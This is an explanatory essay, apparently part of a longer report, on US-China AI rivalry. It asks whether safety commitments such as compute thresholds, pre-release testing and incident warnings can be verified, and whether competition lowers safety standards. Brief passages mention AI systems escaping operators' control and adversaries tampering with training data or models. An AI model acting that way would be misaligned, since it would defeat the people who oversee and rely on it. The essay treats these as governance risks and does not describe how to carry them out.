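# Can rival states compete over AI and still verify each other's safety commitments?

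## What rivals would promise about AI, and what it means to verify a promise

The United States and China treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a national security contest. Both governments also say some of its risks call for joint action, since a system that helps terrorists make a weapon or escapes its operators' control could do harm far from the country that built it. A May 2026 summit in Beijing produced a plan for government talks on AI safety. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, those talks begin while the two states continue to compete over chips, military uses, talent and commercial markets.

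States competing over AI are in a *security competition*, in which each state judges a technology by how it affects its power relative to an adversary. A *safety commitment* is a state's promise to limit, test, declare or keep human control over some AI activity for safety. A state that keeps such a promise alone may fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests that states may cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance. *Verification* is the whole process of judging whether another party is keeping its commitments.

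### The security dilemma

China and the United States did not always treat AI as a security matter. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, recalls years when Chinese and American researchers met at the same conferences and their companies competed in a fairly open market. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, attributes the change to Washington, which came to see AI first as a core technology of national competition and then as a national security priority. China now sees the American rules and alliances around AI as containment, and the United States sees China's progress as a systemic challenge. An American scholar might assign the blame differently. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this pattern the *security dilemma*, in which the measures one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind.

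Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states have few ways to protect themselves that are as harmless as a householder putting bars on the windows, which alarms only criminals. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built up its own fleet before the First World War, Britain thought the fleet could only be meant for use against it. Jervis thinks the British were right about this but overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany. AI can create the same problem. A model that can find flaws in a country's own power-grid software can probably find them in a rival's, and an outsider cannot easily tell which use its owners intend.

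Two states can end up in a race that neither wants. Jervis borrows Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they keep their posts around a stag. Every hunter prefers the stag, but any of them will chase a rabbit if he expects another to do so first. Two states in this position face a *trust dilemma*: each prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. (The section on payoff models discusses whether Washington and Beijing really rank the outcomes this way.) Suspicion can also narrow the options a state considers. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which covered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but omitted the possibility that neither would build.

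In Jervis's analysis, the main driver of the security dilemma is how much a state loses if it cooperates and the other side exploits it. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does. Verification reduces that loss by giving early notice of cheating, even if it does nothing to make the rival honest. But no instrument can guarantee future compliance, because leaders cannot bind their successors, and a state that complies today may have different aims in five years.

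### Five kinds of promise

Nobody can check a promise to "develop AI responsibly". Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) leave declarations of intent out of their long survey of possible agreements, *Verification for International AI Governance*, because, they argue, only conduct with observable results can be verified. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, likewise ask in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims".

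The table lists five kinds of commitment, what an outsider would have to observe to verify each one, and the verdict Harack and colleagues gave in July 2025 on the nearest type of agreement in their survey. In the table, *compute* means the chips that run AI, or the number of arithmetic operations they carry out.

| Commitment | What an outsider would have to observe | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious work? |
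|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the other side of AI incidents | That each warning is true and complete, and that nobody kept an incident quiet | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Test models before release | That the tested model is the one in use, that the results are genuine, and that no untested model is in use | No | Yes |
| Observe a compute threshold | How many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they have computed | No | Yes |
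| Keep weapons under human control | How the software in a weapon and the people in command of it behave | Very limited | Limited |
| Halt some development | That the banned work is going on nowhere, at known sites or hidden ones | No | Yes, for work in data centres |

Incident warnings are the easiest promise for rivals to make. Xiao lists system failures and accidents among the subjects of low political sensitivity on which the two countries could start exchanges. An outsider can examine a warning that arrives, but the absence of a warning is harder to interpret, since it may mean that nothing happened or that someone hid an incident. The favourable verdict in the table applies to sharing knowledge about risks. For a system that detects emergencies in AI computing, Harack and colleagues answer "no" today and "maybe" in five years.

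Baker and colleagues give an example of testing before release. States could require developers to measure how far each new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems, increases access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it and show through further tests that it had done so before releasing the model at large scale. An outsider could check that the developer followed this procedure, but could not confirm that the model is safe by looking inside it. Current techniques for reading the inner workings of such systems are inadequate for that, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Baker and colleagues also caution that a state can prove that a model scored below an agreed mark on an agreed test even if the test was the wrong one.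 This caution applies to every commitment in the table.

A compute threshold is one form of *safety threshold*, an agreed level of risk, capability or computation beyond which development or use must stop or meet extra conditions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that negotiators could express it as a total number of operations (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP per second). The total suits a limit on a *training run*, the computation that produces a model, rather than on later use of the model. Compute attracts negotiators because the largest training runs need big clusters of physical chips, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. According to the UN board, a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. But the number of operations is only a proxy for danger, and as training methods improve, developers can get more capability out of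 the same number.

Human control of weapons is the hardest of the five to observe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a comparison with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. There is also a political reason for the low mark in the table, since armed forces are less willing to open their weapons to a rival than companies are to open their data centres.

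To verify a halt, an outsider has to establish that the halted work is not happening. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Some are for finding covert projects, some for monitoring organisations that have declared high-risk work, and others for checking how declared chips are used or stopping the technology from spreading. Research can also advance on paper and in small experiments, so monitors of a research halt would have to track people as well as machines.

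Baker and colleagues split verification of any rule on large-scale computing into two tasks. The verifier must confirm that declared activity is what its owners say it is, and that there is no *undeclared programme*, meaning restricted activity at sites or on chips hidden from the verifier. Inspectors with good instruments can settle questions about a declared site, but they cannot rule out a hidden one, however many clean inspections they complete.

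### Evidence, judgement and response

Arms controllers distinguish between monitoring, verification and enforcement, which people run together in everyday speech. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft, a retired State Department official, defines *monitoring* as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and uses *verification* only for the political judgement on whether a party is meeting it. *Enforcement* then consists of incentives to comply and penalties for failing to. Suppose a data centre draws far more electricity than its declared work should need. Reading the meter is monitoring. Deciding whether the reading points to a secret training run or a faulty cooling system is the central judgement in verification, and any sanctions that follow are enforcement.

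Inspectors usually report evidence and leave governments to decide whether it shows a violation. Under the bilateral treaties that Ifft describes, inspection teams could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to keep visits civil and partly because the judgment might depend on intelligence they had not seen. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* accepts that no treaty is "100% verifiable" and describes two standards that the US government has used. In the 1970s, officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which also meant detecting smaller violations that might call for a political response. The report finds that, in practice, officials defending a treaty before the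 Senate described the two standards in similar terms.

States gather evidence of compliance in two main ways. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, used without the other side's help. The United States and Russia would run theirs with or without a treaty. An *on-site inspection* is a visit to a facility by foreign or international inspectors, under agreed rules and with the host's consent. Hosts worry about what else inspectors will see, so many proposals provide for *managed access*, which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds a third category for AI, methods that depend on rules about the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues expect national technical means to reveal a rival's AI activity in broad outline, such as its investment in data centres and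 power supply, but not to show reliably what the machines inside are computing.

Responses to a violation range from a quiet request for an explanation, through rebukes and economic sanctions, to military action. The injured state can also leave the treaty. Detecting violations does little good if no response is likely. Many American critics of the Cold War treaties made this objection, arguing that the Soviet Union would cheat and the United States would see it but do nothing. They feared *breakout*, which means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. American planners worried that the Soviet Union could bring out and deploy a hidden stock of missiles. For AI, the equivalent might be a secret training run that produces a much more capable model.

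### An example agreement

The *example agreement*, a hypothetical case used here to make these terms concrete, requires the United States and China to declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. It is adapted from a reference case in *Proving the Negative* by Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. Daley calls his case "deliberately demanding" and warns against treating it as a model to implement directly. A real arrangement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

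Suppose a company in Shanghai plans a run above the threshold. It must declare the run in advance. During the run, Chinese law requires the company and the data centre's operator to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. American law requires the same of American firms. A technical secretariat, which both governments control, receives a narrow selection of those records and compares them with chip inventories and evidence from other monitoring. If the figures do not match, the secretariat can ask for *challenge access*, a visit prompted by suspicion and conducted under managed-access rules. The two governments have agreed beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. Daley suggests that these could be closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

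Under this agreement, a run of any size remains lawful as long as its owner declares it and admits the monitors. Nobody has to test the finished model or hold it back. Each state gets warning, which Daley considers a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but still a useful one. He explicitly assumes that both states value protection from surprise more than secrecy, which is plausible only while neither expects a small lead to last. A state that thought it was about to win permanently would have no reason to sign.

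If the secretariat learns of a forbidden run only after the company has trained and copied the model, the agreement has supplied, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". He therefore wants evidence to arrive during training and challenges to proceed quickly. He leaves open the threshold, the size of undeclared run that monitors must be able to catch, and the odds of catching it. Engineers can say what is detectable, but governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

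### Three positions

Some argue that a security contest lowers safety standards because companies and governments cut corners when they fear coming second. Miles Brundage makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Others think states should rely on a lead in AI and on deterrence, because a rival may sign an agreement and then cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, expects China to do so (NIPP, 2026). A third view is that rivals can bind each other if compliance can be checked. Harack and colleagues think such checks could be possible for computing in data centres within a few years.

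A person can hold more than one of these views. Brundage, for instance, also calls for common standards and verification. The disagreements that matter are narrower. One is whether speed itself raises the danger or whether, as Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection, a long and uncertain lead-up to powerful AI raises it more. Another is whether each state prefers joint restraint to its own chance of winning. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing there, doubt that a state could prove compliance without exposing its military and economic secrets, because civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart. Even if it could, monitors would have to find an undeclared programme before the state running it gained an advantage from breakout, and the state that received their report would have to be willing to act on it.

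## The case that a security contest lowers safety standards

Suppose that a week before launch, a company's tests show that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. If the company has decided in advance how much help is too much, it delays the launch. A company that thinks it is racing a hostile power may instead ask whether launching would do more harm than letting the rival build a comparable model first. By that standard, a company that fears its rival enough can justify almost any risk.

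This change of yardstick is the first step in the argument that a security contest lowers safety standards. Fear of helping the rival then gives companies and armed forces a reason to keep their failures secret, so fewer outsiders can object. They also time launches to the rival's progress, which leaves less time for testing. The rival sees them rushing and speeds up too, which is the security dilemma again. All this can happen without anyone choosing to be reckless, if each company or government makes one reasonable-looking exception after another.

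The worry predates the current generation of models. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict.

### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) set out the first step in most detail in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, and they start from the nuclear engineering of the Cold War. Chauncey Starr worked on the Manhattan Project and later moved to commercial nuclear power, where he pioneered risk calculation. He held that engineers should estimate how often a system will fail and how many people it will kill, while society should decide, through its elected representatives and regulators, how much of that risk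 to tolerate. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that letting technical experts also decide how much risk to tolerate was a mark of an autocratic society.

Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular equipment. One common scale has four "safety integrity levels". A protective system at level 1 may fail up to one in ten times it is needed, and one at level 4, the strictest, up to one in 10,000. A *safety case* is the argument, backed by evidence, that a given system in a given setting is acceptably safe. Aviation regulators similarly certify a specific aircraft design against rules for that kind of aircraft, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

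Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable for the general-purpose models that companies now offer to armed forces. Governments have not agreed on a tolerable level of risk, so developers use their own. Khlaaf and Myers West call the result *safety revisionism*, in which developers keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but replace its methods with vaguer ones. Developers call a model safe if it follows its makers' intentions or lacks certain dangerous abilities, while an engineer would ask whether the whole system could hurt the people around it. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target, whereas an engineer uses one to show that a system meets an existing target. A "red team" in cybersecurity stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI companies red-teaming usually means probing a model for harmful outputs and then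 adjusting its safeguards. Companies also promise that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they give no probability and do not define catastrophe.

Competition with China becomes an excuse for lowering safety standards. If fast adoption is a sign of American strength, a long approval process seems to help China. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West quote him and reply that power plants are reliable because engineers worried about safety.

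The paper shows more convincingly that the numbers are missing than why they are. Engineers have no accepted way to calculate a failure rate for a model that people use for thousands of different tasks, and a government without a rival would face the same problem. Starr also worked out his limits during an arms race, so a security contest evidently does not always lower standards. But his limits applied to power stations, while the superpowers were competing over bombs. With AI, civilian and military customers may be using the same model.

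### Secrecy, haste and alarm

Companies conceal how they build and test their AI models, and armed forces classify how they use them, so outsiders can examine neither when judging whether a model is fit for a military task. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to create a framework for evaluating such models. The task force tested general capabilities instead of applying the department's usual safety procedures. Its work then passed to a new unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which promised "rapid user-centric experimentation" and gave few details of how it would test anything.

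The evidence that deadlines shorten testing is thinner. In 2025, The Decoder, a trade publication, noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. That fits the argument, but OpenAI was also competing with American companies for customers, and the reports do not show which rival it had in mind.

Alarm is easier to document, because each government has made statements that the other can quote. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this alongside similar calls from company leaders. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy the "high ground" in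 core AI technologies, and China's UN ambassador accusing "a certain developed country" in 2023 of seeking technological hegemony. A planner in either country could read the other side's statements and conclude that their own side had to move quickly.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the rhetoric of the AI race since the 2018 paper, thinks that Americans have invented much of the contest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", where he writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who tell it, he writes, stand to gain through investments or looser rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reproduces his conclusion that "US-associated actors" are behind almost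 all the talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

Xi's speeches show that China wants to lead in AI, but not that it is racing to build a superintelligence before the United States does, so they are consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. *Against racing to AGI* likewise concluded in July 2025 that the two countries were not yet in a race to AGI, although the rhetoric had moved that way. This could change if American officials act for long enough as if China were racing, because Chinese officials would then have good reason to race.

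### Does the sacrifice buy security?

Someone could accept all this and still think that staying ahead of an authoritarian rival justifies lower standards. The next section gives the case for a national lead. Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, tries to refute that case on its own terms. Setting aside whether the race is real, he asks whether giving up regulation would help a country win it and whether winning would make the country safer.

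Abiri calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up its logic as "win first, tidy up later". His main examples are American. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, dismissing its safeguards as "onerous". In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred the states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Congress did not enact the ban. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

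Abiri disputes the first assumption with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26 per cent in January 2024 to 1.70 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and its companies had attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Knowledge still spread between the two countries through published models, falling costs and researchers who changed jobs. These figures are nearly two years old, and a small difference in test scores can hide a larger difference in capability. Abiri also concedes that even a short lead might be worth having if it delivered something decisive.

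Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from other industries. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator fixed timetables and more resources. British financial start-ups that joined a regulator's supervised testing scheme raised 15 per cent more funding. Abiri admits that bad rules can do damage, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs. These cases show that a regulator can be quick, but not that it can be quick enough for AI. Ten months is a long wait in a field where, by Abiri's own account, a lead disappears within months. He can answer that such a lead was hardly worth protecting, but his argument would then depend mainly on the third assumption.

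The AI Now paper has the more concrete evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that weak standards harm the armed forces that adopt them. A military model that shares data or components with a commercial one inherits its weaknesses. An adversary can tamper with the training data or the finished model, and may be able to extract personal information that helps it choose targets. Errors also build up when one system's output feeds into another. The Israeli military used general-purpose models, which were known to be poor at Arabic, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza. The results could feed into systems that recommended targets. A separate algorithm used mobile-phone signals to estimate how many civilians were near a target, so it missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. The US Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models were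 "not recommended for operational use cases".

Khlaaf and Myers West add that civilian regulators often borrow military standards, so low standards for weapons could spread to policing or the power grid. Abiri's list of dangers is broader, covering cheap disinformation, help with biological weapons and, eventually, systems that nobody can control. The two papers disagree sharply about the last danger. Khlaaf and Myers West regard talk of existential risk as speculation that companies use to justify haste, while Abiri sees the possible loss of control as a reason to slow down.

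However that dispute is resolved, a rushed system can weaken the country that deploys it. It is harder to say whether it would weaken the country more than having no system while an adversary has one. The answer probably differs between a translation tool and a program that finds flaws in enemy networks.

### What companies promise if a rival goes ahead

The most direct evidence that companies adjust their safety thresholds in response to rivals is in their own policies. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards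 "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the competitor's. That last condition makes the rival's safeguards the standard for OpenAI's own, as the argument predicts. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

Anthropic dropped a safety pledge when it completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. In the May 2025 version, it had undertaken to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that the required safeguards were in place. The company now describes that older policy as a promise to reduce its own risks whatever other developers did. One executive told TIME, Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from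 regulators.

In an appendix on competitors to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic makes two conditional promises about what it calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and wait if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might still pause in such cases, and added in July that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

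Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen. Some of its plans do not depend on rivals, including a promise to maintain or improve its current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. Competition can also raise standards. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it.

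Both conditional promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing. For the first, Anthropic requires "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, and for the second, "strong evidence" of the others' precautions. It expects that it will often have neither. Governments face the same verification problem on a larger scale. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

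Competition does not explain every loosening of safety commitments. Anthropic (2026) also justified the February rewrite by saying that its preset capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. In October 2024 the company had extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, saying that the risks in question did not call for it. Anthropic did not cite competition in any of these explanations, though a critic may doubt them.

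### National rivals or commercial ones?

The competitor clauses are about other developers, and most of the leading ones are American. Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise sees the race as a whole as mainly a contest among US companies. If every Chinese laboratory closed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for customers, staff and investment. The clauses therefore show that competition loosens safety thresholds, but they cannot show that a contest between states does so.

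Companies also invoke China when safety is not the issue. OpenAI has argued that certain copyright rules would damage America's prospects in the AI race. Abiri recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, in his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A company that opposes a rule for ordinary commercial reasons can always cite national security, and if the rule is dropped soon afterward, an observer may wrongly conclude that security concerns were the cause.

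China's record is mixed. Its government relaxed its draft rules on generative AI in July 2023, dropping a general licensing requirement, and some scholars think it wanted to give Chinese companies an edge. But it kept mandatory security assessments, which Abiri, drawing on Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Because Chinese rules also enforce political control over what chatbots can say, the delay is weak evidence that Beijing puts safety before speed, but it does show that a government can hold back its own companies even when it believes it is in a strategic contest.

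Security rivalry probably lowers safety standards more by making it harder for governments to regulate than by frightening engineers. When companies compete by cutting corners, the usual remedy is a law that binds all of them, so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of every leading developer. But an American rule does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, and opponents of regulation can say so whenever a bill comes up. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style rules. This argument does not always succeed, as the failure of the ten-year ban shows. Companies would still compete without China, but politicians would have one less reason not to regulate them.

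This mechanism is plausible, but neither Abiri nor the AI Now paper measures its effect. A proper test would compare similar products, or the same regulator, with and without a foreign rival. Formal models of races, covered in a later section, can show when the pressure to cut corners should appear, but not how strong it is in Washington or Beijing.

### What security agencies could add

The best reply to the whole argument is that treating AI as a security matter brings in people who can make it safer. Security agencies employ weapons specialists who can judge whether a model's answers would help an attacker. They also have guarded facilities and long experience guarding against foreign spies. A government can give them the authority to stop a release. No company has that authority over its competitors, so in a purely commercial race there may be nobody who can stop one.

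Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves asked for some of this help. In their March 2025 submissions to the US government, Abiri reports, they called for federal agencies that could quickly assess powerful models and share classified intelligence about threats. Anthropic also expects, in its policy, that the most capable systems will need protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, which a private company would struggle to provide alone. Some of the strict standards that Khlaaf and Myers West want to preserve are military. The Department of Defense's system safety standard, for example, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the rest.

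But an agency that can stop a release may also be the one most eager to use the system. Task Force Lima belonged to the same department as that safety standard and did not follow it. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about Britain's AI Security Institute, which dropped the word "Safety" from its name in February 2025. They argue that it also relies on tests of general capability. Such tests may be good at showing whether a model would help a terrorist, but they reveal much less about whether it is reliable enough to help an officer choose targets.

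Secrecy limits how far a state's safety measures can reassure a rival. If an American agency tests a model in secret and orders its developer to hold it back, Americans may be safer, but China has no way of knowing that this happened or of distinguishing the halt from a secret programme.

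## The case for relying on a lead, export controls and deterrence

If neither government can tell whether the other has stopped, a promise to stop endangers whichever one keeps it. Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above some size, and only the United States complies. A hidden Chinese project could then overtake American laboratories, which would have kept working without the treaty. On this reasoning, an agreement with an adversary who can cheat undetected is worse than none, and the safer course is for the more careful country to get far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken.

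### A lead large enough to spend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his long June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in a much shorter time, so a country that was months behind at that point might never catch up. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that economic and military predominance was at stake. If the race was close, any limits would be "extremely unstable", because each side would be tempted to break out and would expect the other to be tempted too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who rejects this conclusion, quotes his passage on a treaty in full. The passage is about 140 words long and does not discuss how anyone might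 verify a treaty.

Aschenbrenner cared about the size of the lead as well as who held it. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work while AI was improving fastest, but a lead of one or two months would not. He also thought the United States should offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a share of the benefits in return for limits on its own work.

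American officials now make a simpler case for keeping the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ten days earlier he had said that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, even as they prepared to exchange methods for testing models. In September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reasoning differs from that of Aschenbrenner, who wanted a lead so that the country could be more cautious.

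The Chinese counterpart to this position puts self-reliance before limits. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, including chips and basic software, and for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. He did not say that limits must wait. But a government that depends on its adversary's chips has a reason to become independent before accepting a ceiling on computing, since a ceiling agreed today might lock in its disadvantage. China followed a similar order with nuclear weapons, testing its first bomb in 1964 and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

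Aschenbrenner would offer terms when China has plainly lost, but China has the most reason to accept limits when it is no longer behind. If both governments insist on negotiating from strength, they may never find a time that suits them both.

### How chip controls are meant to work

The United States has tried to secure its lead mainly by restricting China's access to chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the October 2022 controls aimed to strangle China's AI and supercomputing industries by denying them high-end chips. Earlier controls had tried to target only China's military. CSIS argues that this could not work because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties the armed forces closely to commercial companies.

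The designers of the controls assumed that capability depends on the quality of the chips multiplied by their quantity. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that they therefore limited a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips, since developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. A Chinese company with slower or fewer chips can still build a given model, but it needs more time or money and can run fewer experiments, while American companies move on to the next model.

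Chinese companies found ways around the limits. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on Nvidia's H800, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, and reportedly trained an earlier model on chips it had stockpiled before the 2022 controls, according to CSIS (2025). Its success is therefore weak evidence of what the controls could do once the stockpiles aged. Other companies rented restricted chips by the hour. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlytek, which used Nvidia's A100 through cloud providers without importing any.

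### The rule of November 2026

A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeting rented computing took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, far fewer than a frontier training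 run uses. Operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites, and the rule also covers chips that an operator switches to Chinese customers after the original sale.

Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. The government is taking public comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

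Early evidence of the effect comes from unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They said Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing. This forecast assumes a complete cutoff, which the rule may not produce. Moonshot had good reason to care about access, since *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that it was looking for more of Nvidia's advanced chips to build a much larger model.

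A second Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its November launch date for a flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. One person told The Business Times that the new rule could push the launch into 2027, and that part of the delay so far came from American companies' defences against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model a quarter of that size and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the company has already made up for some of the computing power it lacks.

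### How long is the American lead?

On public tests, the best models that anyone can download are about three months behind the best ones that companies sell as a service, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better downloadable model.

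By that arithmetic, a longer release cycle could leave Moonshot further behind. If it starts each cycle 64 days behind, it ends about eight months behind after waiting six months, or about fourteen months behind after waiting a year. The national gap would grow less, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

Other measures show a longer lead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual delay at about four months in September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best downloadable model, from Z.AI, was six to seven months behind in hacking ability. A joint British and American government assessment in July gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals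 in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). One of the tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

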